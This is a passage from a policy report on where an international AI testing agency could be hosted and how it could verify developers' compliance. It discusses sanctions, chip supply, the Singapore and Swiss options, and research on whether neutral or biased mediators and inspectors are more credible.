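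Moving an international body from The Hague to neutral Geneva would not shield it from American sanctions. Swiss banks need dollars too, and an American software company has to obey the same sanctions law in both cities. The host country can still help by catching spies, admitting visitors and pressing for the body to get an account at a central bank.

The court is an extreme case, because it claims the power to imprison citizens of a country that never joined. The United States has not sanctioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it helped to found and whose budget it can influence. If Washington joined an AI agency, it would be more likely to use its contributions and votes, as it did against Bustani, than sanctions. If other governments founded an agency without the United States, and that agency then announced that American models were unsafe, its position would be much closer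 to the court's.

Either kind of agency would have a longer shopping list than a court.

| Purchase | Likely suppliers under American or Chinese law | After a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and their software | Nvidia, AMD; Huawei | Installed chips keep running, but without spare parts or updates |
| Access to closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; Chinese developers of unreleased models | Tests stop at once |
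| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba | Tests stop, and stored results may be lost |
| Servers and network equipment | Dell, Cisco; Lenovo, Huawei | Repairs become slower |
| Email, office software and code storage | Microsoft, Google | Work is disrupted until staff move to open-source programs |
| Payments | Visa, Mastercard, and banks anywhere that need dollars | Salaries and bills go unpaid unless a central bank helps |
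| Batteries for backup power | CATL and other Chinese manufacturers | Existing batteries last for years, and South Korea makes others |

The agency could prepare for much of this. It could own its chips instead of renting them, run open-source office software from the first day and keep results on its own machines. It could still use published weights it had already downloaded.

Buying from both countries would help with ordinary goods such as servers, where one supplier can replace another. It would help much less with AI chips, because the agency would probably need Nvidia chips to check American training runs and Huawei chips to check Chinese ones. Each government could then stop the checks on its own developers by cutting off the supply of its chips, while the checks on its rival continued.

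## Small and middle powers as hosts: the Nordic call, Singapore and Geneva

The governments that most want an international AI institution control few of the things it would have to buy. Norway and Finland led a call for one in September 2026. Most of the countries pushing for global controls use advanced AI but don't produce it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. They could still provide the site. Singapore and Switzerland are plausible candidates because both have AI expertise and often receive rival governments, but each has done things that a great power could object to.

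### The Nordic call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Journal that Mark Carney of Canada had agreed to join within ten minutes of getting his message. On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters. It has three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
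- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The first signatories included Germany, Australia, Spain, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica and signed the agreement for China's organisation. The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland stayed out, and Switzerland was not on the first list. By late November the number of states had grown to 32, according to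 Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The leaders did not say where the institution should sit, which capabilities would count as thresholds, or whether its staff could enter a data centre. The sponsors had different bodies in mind. Stubb personally preferred an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would take up the subject, since both groups are more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Carney had suggested a "technology stability" board.

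These bodies would distribute power very differently. China has no seat in the G7. The G20 includes both China and the United States but, like the G7, has no permanent headquarters. A UN agency could have one, and most of its members would be countries without frontier developers, which is what the US government fears. The Call was easy to sign because it left these questions open. A draft that gave inspectors the right to enter German or Emirati data centres would probably have had fewer signatories.

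UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He can't create one himself, because that takes a decision by member states.

### Singapore's framework convention

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares this to the UN climate convention. Under such a convention, countries first agree on principles and set up institutions, then negotiate specific duties in later agreements.

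This can take a long time. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on emissions, did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The ozone treaties were faster. The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, less than four years after the framework convention of March 1985. Even that could be too slow for AI. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase more than a hundredfold in four years. The thresholds would therefore have to be in an annex that a board could revise without a new treaty.

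Balakrishnan also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency in Geneva that sets technical standards. He wanted every country to have a meaningful role in it. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, governments that disagree about rules could begin with comparable tests and a quick way to report serious incidents across borders. That would be a sensible start, because neither requires the United States to accept a world regulator.

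### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Early reports listed six signatory states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Al Bayan reported that those three took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may include participants who had not yet signed. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

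Unlike the Nordic call, the Paris text has companies among its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and several smaller developers. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion without signing, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Subject | Nordic call | Paris Call |
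|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Companies should give evaluators enough access, and testing before deployment should be mandatory | Developers support it where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk |
| Results | Governments should strengthen transparency | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories commit to information sharing and early warning |
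| Shutdown | No specific demand | Developers build ways to shut down models they control |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | Signatories will explore whether a mechanism for reporting incidents would help |

The promise on testing is also limited to what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording would probably cover the White House's request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from the British institute. If a similar request came in December, both companies could comply and still say they were keeping their promise.

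CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. The criticism is fair, but a public collection of test results in one format would still be useful. In the joint tests of Llama, the institutes had to exchange code before they could explain why their scores differed.

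Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets. This would give middle powers much more influence, because it depends on having customers rather than chips. It could also provoke American retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. A country that excluded an American model might find it harder to get chips for a testing centre.

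### A panel, a dialogue and a summit in Barbados

The UN already has two AI bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025. It has 40 members, according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, and writes annual reports on non-military AI and shorter briefs on urgent problems. Its first brief, on losing human control of AI, came out on the day of the Nordic call, and Guterres invited AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

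The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in such discussions, as UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reported. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*, so delegates will need American visas.

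Neither body tests models or inspects sites. The panel can report that models have become more dangerous, but only from evidence that others produce. The dialogue can't send inspectors, though it can show which countries want them.

The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models in March 2025, and an international project to develop a testing system from it began in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the evaluation work. Hosting the project in Geneva may not convince American developers that its tests are neutral. The ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said in Geneva in July 2026 that binding global rules were essentially unachievable for now.

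Guterres tried a more modest approach on 23 November, at a summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reported that Guterres also wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build AI expertise in poorer countries, but that the hosts' declaration named no donors and there was no sign of American or Chinese commitments.

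Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, demanded that a developer pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government be able to cut off a model it had bought. A contract could provide for this without an international agency. But cutting off models would protect Barbados only from those it had bought, and the agent that attacked the bank might run on a server in another country.

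### Singapore: close to both sides and to the chip trade

Singapore has hosted difficult meetings, including those between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015 and between Trump and Kim Jong Un of North Korea in 2018. The US Navy uses Singapore's bases, and China is the country's largest trading partner. A host has to be able to explain each side to the other, as Balakrishnan did in New York in September. According to The Straits Times, he told an audience that China had missed the industrial revolution and did not intend to miss AI as well.

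Singapore has AI contacts in both the United States and China. In April 2025 about 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from leading American developers and Chinese universities, met there to discuss AI safety. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after deployment. The participants did not represent their governments, so the report doesn't commit either country, but it shows that American and Chinese experts can agree on which problems need work. The national programme AI Singapore has built language models on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The government's testers have also led joint exercises in the international network, so Singapore could supply some of the operator's staff as well as the site.

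In the chip trade, Singapore is closer to the American side. It signed the declaration that launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025, but less than 2% of sales by value were shipped there. Most of this is ordinary business, since large companies often handle their invoices in one office and send the goods elsewhere, but the practice makes it harder to trace a chip from its invoice to its final location.

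In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The case involved about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and a Singaporean minister said it was unclear whether that was their final destination.

The case does not rule Singapore out as a host. Singapore's authorities brought the charges, and an agency based there would be near records it needs. But American officials might think Singapore had let too many chips through, while Chinese officials might see the prosecution as help with an American embargo. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls but will act against companies that deceive their suppliers, and an inspector would need similar independence.

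Electricity is a practical limit on hosting in Singapore. The country restricted new data centres from 2019 to 2022, partly because of their power use, and about 95% of its electricity comes from imported natural gas. The 65-megawatt testing centre considered earlier would add less than 5% to the roughly 1,400 megawatts of existing data centres. Singapore could manage that, but the agency would have to worry about gas shipments as well as its other supplies. In the same UN speech, Balakrishnan complained about the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's liquefied gas passes.

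### Switzerland: a famous neutral with American chips

Switzerland plans to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Geneva already has the ITU, many other UN offices and diplomats from most countries, so an AI secretariat could begin work there quickly.

Switzerland also has a public AI programme. Its International Computing and AI Network (ICAIN) pools computing power, data and researchers for projects in health, climate, agriculture and humanitarian aid, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). One project with AI Singapore adapts a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. The model's weights, training data and methods are open, so anyone can check how it was made, which is impossible with most frontier models.

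Apertus is much smaller than those models. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or piece of text. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about an eightieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example. The Alps supercomputer, on which the team trained Apertus, has over 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. If they were as fast as the H100s in that example, Alps could check two runs of that example's size every 90 days, but Swiss scientists would have to stop using it for anything else.

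More chips would need American approval. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration divided the world into three groups for exports of AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Norway, Finland, Canada and the Netherlands, could buy almost freely. Switzerland and Singapore were in the middle group, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027. The 48,000-chip testing centre would have used 96% of that limit. The rule exempted small orders and approved operators, and a country could double its limit through an agreement with Washington. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, before companies had to comply. But the rule had kept Switzerland out of the top group even though it was a rich, friendly democracy, and a later American government could draw up a new list.

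Swiss neutrality has also become more controversial. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. The law of neutrality forbids military support for one side in a war but allows economic sanctions, so the government could argue that it was still neutral. But that August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral.

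Swiss citizens disagree about this too. In April 2024 campaigners submitted a popular initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. It would stop Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war unless the UN required them, though Switzerland could still prevent others from using it to evade sanctions. The government opposed the initiative because it wanted to keep its freedom to act. Stricter neutrality might make an AI agency in Geneva more acceptable to Russia but could annoy the Americans and Europeans who would supply the agency's equipment.

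Russia's complaint matters less for AI than it would for an arms treaty, because the main dispute is between the United States and China. Switzerland has not adopted the EU's human rights sanctions on China, and American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Geneva in May 2025. Choosing Singapore would not solve the problem with Russia either, since Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia in March 2022.

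| Question | Testing centre in Singapore | Testing centre in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the site? | Singapore | Switzerland |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | American and Chinese companies; Singapore has experienced testers | American and Chinese companies; Switzerland has strong universities and a public supercomputer |
| Who pays and appoints? | Undecided | Undecided |
| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | The United States and China | The United States and China |

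### A smaller role for Geneva

Daniel Stauffacher, who heads the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would give the city a role mainly in meetings and standards. His *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) proposes three layers of rules. The first is a binding agreement on loss of control and the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP to train and had capabilities well beyond earlier ones. In the second layer, countries would cooperate voluntarily on tests and incident reports. In the third, they would decide everything else themselves, such as how to regulate content or where to allow AI in public services.

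His precedent is banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could endanger the world economy and left most other banking rules to each country. The rules for AI would likewise depend on what a model could do and apply equally to American and Chinese developers. The UN panel would review the threshold regularly. In return for accepting the rules, poorer countries would get help with computing power and open models.

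The narrow scope is attractive because a government could join without giving up control of its schools, hospitals or smaller AI companies. But Stauffacher does not assign anyone to inspect the developers covered by the binding agreement. In banking, national supervisors do most of the inspecting. If AI followed the same model, Geneva could host the discussions without anyone there examining a frontier model, and the United States and China would each have to rely on the other's regulator, as they would under the certification plan that Trager and colleagues published in 2023.

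### Crypto AG

For decades, more than 100 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina, bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company near the Swiss city of Zug, partly because it came from a neutral country. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company, and they weakened many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and from German and Swiss television revealed the full story in February 2020.

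The Soviet Union and China, which had the most reason to worry about American spying, never bought the machines, so Swiss neutrality failed to reassure them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and had later used the arrangement itself, but that the government did not learn of this until late 2019.

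An AI agency could make the same mistake as Crypto AG's customers. Suppose American and Chinese negotiators can't agree on whose network taps to use in data centres and choose a Swiss manufacturer as a compromise, though neither side knows who ultimately owns it or who designed its chips. Both should check the taps as thoroughly as if an American company had made them. The agency should also require its suppliers to disclose their owners, although a secret owner would presumably lie.

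In Switzerland's favour, its parliament investigated the affair and published its conclusions, which many other possible hosts would have kept secret. But the report came 50 years after the sale, which would be far too late for an AI developer whose weights had leaked.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps copies of important databases in a "data embassy", a Luxembourg government data centre where the computers holding them remain under Estonian authority. The Estonian government depends heavily on digital records and wanted copies that would survive an invasion or a major cyberattack, so it signed an agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017.

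The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects ordinary embassies, but governments wrote it in 1961 with diplomats and paper archives in mind. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore made a separate treaty to cover the Estonian servers and data held in Luxembourg. Luxembourg officials may not enter the Estonian area without Estonia's consent, and Luxembourg may not search or seize the servers or data. Luxembourg provides and protects the building, while Estonia controls its own systems.

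AI developers could use this arrangement to send weights abroad without giving up legal control. Suppose a testing centre in Geneva contains an American room and a Chinese room. Each government owns the servers in its room, keeps the keys and brings in the weights of its own country's models. The agency's staff run agreed tests through a connection that lets out only the results. Swiss police can't enter either room, and neither can the agency without permission. The United States would need to trust Switzerland much less than if the agency held American weights on its own machines.

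But the agency would have to trust the Americans more. It could still check their model weights against earlier cryptographic commitments, though it could not stop them from locking the room on the day of a test. The agreement would have to count this as a refusal to be tested, because Estonian-style immunity would prevent anyone from entering by force.

Estonia also has an easier task than a testing centre would. Its servers in Luxembourg hold copies of data kept at home, so Estonian officials could keep working if Luxembourg cut the power. A testing centre would have no such backup because it would do its main work on site.

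### When data centres become targets

A host agreement cannot physically protect a data centre from attack. Stauffacher writes that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 because the centres supported one side's military operations. The damage disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war. He dates the strikes to June, but the ICT4Peace study he cites for them appeared in March. Either the month is wrong or the study describes an earlier attack, perhaps one that followed the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February. His account is therefore too uncertain to establish exactly who hit which buildings.

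Whatever those details, a large data centre is vulnerable because it is easy to find, hard to move and full of equipment that even a small fire can ruin. If armed forces use it, an enemy may consider it a legitimate target. An AI agency should therefore avoid renting space in a commercial data centre with military customers, even if renting there is cheaper. It should also do no computing for any armed forces, to give attackers less of an excuse.

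The host would need air defences as well as guards, and it may also depend on a great power to supply those defences. Switzerland ordered Patriot air defence systems from the United States in 2022. In July 2025 the United States told Switzerland that delivery would be late because systems for Ukraine had priority. A neutral country outside every alliance has fewer enemies, but no other country is obliged to lend it interceptors.

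The agency could reduce the damage from an attack by splitting its equipment between two sites. Two centres with 24,000 chips each would cost more in buildings and staff than one with 48,000. If Singapore and Switzerland each hosted one, an attack on either would leave enough chips to check five very large training runs every 90 days. The agency should encrypt the model weights at both sites and store the keys elsewhere, so that nobody could take a usable model from the ruins.

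## What formal models and data say about neutral and powerful third parties

Singapore and Switzerland are possible hosts partly because many people assume that rivals will believe a neutral third party more readily than anyone else. Political scientists have examined this assumption, mostly by studying mediators in wars, and disagree about whether it is true.

### Why a friend's warning can be easier to believe

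In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri did not believe the warning. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, Russian officials warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) attributes the two leaders' different responses to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favoured Britain, so he had a reason to give the same warning even if Britain was bluffing. Russia favoured Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Milosevic into an unnecessary concession.

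Kydd argues that even a mediator who favours neither side and only wants peace has the same problem as Haig. In an example using the values from his graphs, a state holds 60% of a disputed territory. In a war it could expect to end up with 40% and to bear costs worth another 30%. A mediator has learned that the state's neighbour is probably bluffing, but there is a 40% chance that the neighbour would rather fight than accept the present border.

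If the mediator reports this honestly and the state believes it, the state gives up 10% of the territory and the risk of war is 20%. If the mediator instead claims that the neighbour is probably determined to fight, the state gives up about 18% and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always exaggerate, so the state will ignore the mediator's warnings.

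Some bias solves this problem. In this example, a mediator that dislikes war as much as the state does will tell the truth only if it values the state's territory at least 78%, and at most about 138%, as much as the state does. Above the upper limit, it would hide a real threat to save territory.

Kydd's model leaves out bribes and threats, which powerful mediators often use. He also cites a scholar who doubts that the threat of invasion persuaded Milosevic. But his basic idea, that a claim is more credible when it goes against the speaker's bias, applies to AI. If the British institute announced that an American model was dangerous, Washington would find that harder to dismiss than the same announcement from Shanghai. Likewise, the US centre's reports on Chinese models are most convincing where they favour DeepSeek.

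### Mediators who can build trust

*The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), a later working paper, examines a different problem, in which two sides would both gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. The United States and China would be in this position if each was willing to stop a dangerous kind of training but suspected the other of planning to continue in secret.

A simplified version shows when a mediator's assurance is worth something. Suppose the mediator values an agreement that both sides keep at 1 and no agreement at 0. It thinks there is a 40% chance that China will cheat, and the United States will stop training if the mediator vouches for China. If the mediator does not mind China cheating the United States, vouching is worth 0.6 to it, so it will vouch. It would do so even if it were 99% sure that China would cheat. If it values such cheating at −2, the calculation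 changes:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

The mediator now does better by warning the United States. If the chance of cheating were only 20%, vouching would be worth 0.4 and the mediator would vouch instead. Its advice therefore depends on what it has learned, which gives the United States a reason to listen.

The mediator must dislike cheating by either side for both to believe it. A mediator biased towards China could be honest with Beijing about American intentions, but not with Washington about Chinese ones. Bias therefore does harm in this model, although it helps in Kydd's earlier one. He explains that the earlier model left out mediators that actively prefer a compromise. People use "neutral" both for these mediators and for ones that don't care about the outcome. Only a mediator that wants a compromise can build trust in a single negotiation, and even it loses credibility if it is too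 desperate to avoid conflict.

Reputation can make up for a limited amount of bias. A mediator has a reason to be honest if it expects future work and would lose it by vouching for a cheat. Kydd suggests that Scandinavian countries, which specialise in resolving conflicts, could give their diplomats this incentive. This incentive would be weaker for an AI evaluator, because a secret training run might never be discovered, and the evaluator would then lose no work over a false clearance.

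### Great powers that can enforce a settlement

Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, studies great powers that can impose an agreement by force, and finds that strongly biased and unbiased powers are more successful than moderately biased ones. A strongly biased power often secures a settlement because both sides are certain that it will use force. With a moderately biased power, talks tend to fail because the parties doubt its commitment. An unbiased power is more successful because it looks for terms that both sides can accept.

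She supports the model with American and British interventions in the Balkans, where the outside powers were much stronger than the local armies. No outside power has that advantage over the United States or China, so her result is more relevant to an agreement that the two enforce on others, such as a limit on AI training in a smaller country.

### What civil wars show

Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) compares neutral and biased mediation using data on 124 peace agreements from civil wars between 1989 and 2004. Agreements from biased mediation were more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from outsiders and provisions on justice. He argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and so tend to hurry, while biased mediators make sure the text protects the side they favor.

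Outcomes also depended on which side the mediator favoured. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that mediators who favoured the government were particularly good at getting a settlement. They were also more likely to secure an amnesty for the government's side, which may have made peace easier but let people who had abused human rights go free. Mediators who favoured the rebels more often secured a share of political power for them.

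These differences may partly reflect how mediators are chosen. *Luxory of Choice*, Svensson's final report on the project that included the 2009 study, explains that governments and rebels have more reason to seek a friendly mediator when they expect to make large concessions. Such talks might produce detailed guarantees whoever led them. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, disagrees more directly and argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. He also finds that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become mediators, so comparisons of actual mediators leave out some of the best candidates.

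The categories are also rough, because Svensson counts a mediation as biased if any of the mediators is biased, so some of his biased cases include neutral mediators too. He judges bias mainly by whom a mediator has supported in the past, whereas Kydd defines it by what the mediator wants, so the data do not test Kydd's models directly.

Neutral countries can also bring in a more powerful mediator. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which helped draw Washington into the peace process. But neutrality can be hard to maintain when the sides are unequal. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers take part in peace talks in Sri Lanka, and many in the Sinhalese majority came to see it as biased. An AI agency could face the same suspicion if it gave one developer technical help to account for its chips.

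### How inspection differs from mediation

Mediators try to get both sides to sign an agreement, but inspectors may have to report a finding that ends one. The civil war data record signed agreements and their contents, so they cannot show whether neutral or biased inspectors catch more violations. They also mostly concern governments and rebels, who differ much more in power and legal status than the United States and China do.

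Inspectors also differ from the mediators in Kydd's models because they can offer evidence. Nobody in those models can check a mediator's statements directly, so their credibility depends entirely on what the mediator wants. An inspector can produce a log or a chip's serial number, which others can examine even if they distrust the inspector. Motives therefore matter less for inspectors, but they still matter when the evidence is secret or ambiguous. An inspector who wants above all to keep a treaty alive has a reason to overlook a breach, much as Kydd's peace-loving mediator has a reason to exaggerate.

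### Three evaluators and one suspected violation

Suppose other governments want to know whether an American developer has broken an agreed limit on training. From past experience, they think there is a 20% chance that it has. They can ask a neutral institute, a Chinese institute (from the rival power) or a British institute (from an allied country). All the error rates below are invented.

The neutral institute detects 60% of violations and wrongly accuses 2% of innocent developers. The Chinese institute searches harder and accepts weaker evidence, so it detects 90% of violations but wrongly accuses 30% of innocent developers. The British institute reports 45% of violations and wrongly accuses 0.5% of innocent developers. Of 1,000 such cases, 200 would involve violations and 800 would involve innocent developers.

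| Evaluator | Violators accused | Innocent developers accused | Accusations that are right | Clearances that hide a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 120 | 16 | 88% | 9% |
| Rival | 180 | 240 | 43% | 3% |
| Ally | 90 | 4 | 96% | 12% |

For example, the neutral institute makes 136 accusations, of which 120 are right:

120 ÷ (120 + 16) ≈ 0.88

The rival and the ally are each most believable when they speak against their own side's interest, which is Kydd's point about Russia and Serbia, so the rival is most useful when it clears the developer and the ally when it accuses the developer. The neutral institute falls between them in usefulness for both kinds of finding.

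How often an accusation is right depends heavily on how many developers break the limit. If only 2% did, as might be true in routine inspections, an accusation from the same neutral institute would be right about 38% of the time. An agency that inspected many sites would therefore need to check its accusations before publishing them.

### What a mixed panel could add

If all three institutes examine every case and decide by majority vote, and their errors are independent, the panel detects about 73% of violations and wrongly accuses about 0.75% of innocent developers. It does better than the neutral institute on both counts. About 96% of its accusations are correct, and about 6% of the cases it clears are violations.

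The individual votes are also informative. If all three members clear the developer, the chance of a violation falls to 0.8%. If only the Chinese institute accuses it, the chance is about 14%, lower than the original 20%. The panel should therefore publish each member's vote, so that other governments can see whether an accusation came only from the rival.

Members might vote differently once they knew their votes counted. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* concludes that arbitrators probably do favour the party that nominated them, partly because each party can choose someone sympathetic. In the worst case, the Chinese institute would always accuse and the British one always clear, so their votes would cancel out and the neutral institute would decide alone. That would still be better than the Korean armistice commission, which had two members from each side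 and nobody to break a tie.

A shared blind spot would be harder to fix. Suppose 10% of violations occur at sites that none of the three institutes can find, while each institute's overall detection rate stays the same. A unanimous clearance would then leave about a 3.5% chance of a violation, almost the same as a clearance from the Chinese institute alone. The panel's institutes should therefore gather evidence in different ways, since they may all miss the same violation if they rely on one falsified log.

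Studies of mediation offer some support for including third parties sympathetic to each side. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga 2024) examined attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Teams with a mediator biased towards each side were more likely to get an agreement, but only if the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, found that bodies whose members supported both sides did better than bodies whose members were disinterested. These findings are a reason to consider a small group of evaluators before a large one, though neither study measured how often anyone made a false accusation.

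### How much inspectors can see without becoming a threat

A panel can judge only what the inspected state lets it see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms agreements is that inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. If detecting cheating requires more access than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would like to save money on weapons.

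Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, five of which serve its armed forces. If inspectors visit all 50, a rival may learn which buildings to attack in a war. If they skip the five military ones, the government can move forbidden training there.

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. But it is hard to tell how far fear of inspection, rather than other hostility, prevented an agreement in each case.

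Some agreements have avoided the problem by limiting what inspectors see. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Both sides could look for forbidden missiles at the gate without studying everything inside. A gate check would work for AI chips but not for model weights, which can leave a data centre over a network connection.

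A state could safely allow more access if it trusted a neutral inspector to report violations without revealing the location of its military sites. But the hidden antennas in Iraq show that another government may collect this information without the inspector's knowledge, so choosing an inspector from a neutral state is not enough.

### What makes an international body perform well

Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), argues that when international organisations perform poorly, it is mainly because governments use them for narrow national purposes. A common alternative explanation is that poorly supervised officials pursue their own interests. Lall compared organisations using data drawn partly from donor governments' evaluations, and also studied food security bodies. Organisations with more real independence from governments in making policy tended to perform better.

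Written rules could not guarantee that independence. Lall links it to lasting partnerships with certain groups outside national governments, and to work so technical that governments find it hard to control. AI evaluation would easily be technical enough. Partnerships would be riskier, because the outside groups with the most expertise include the developers that the agency would have to test. Universities and independent research groups would be safer partners.

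His results have two limits. Donor governments supplied many of the ratings, and what they value in a development agency may differ from what an arms inspector needs. Governments may also leave an organisation alone because it performs well, in which case its independence would be partly a result of its success.

### Who inspects under existing treaties

Arms control treaties provide more direct evidence. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. They separated inspections by the parties themselves from those by an international institution.

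| Finding | Bilateral treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms with institutional inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses against interfering with national surveillance | 10 | 0 |
| Clauses against concealment from it | 7 | 0 |

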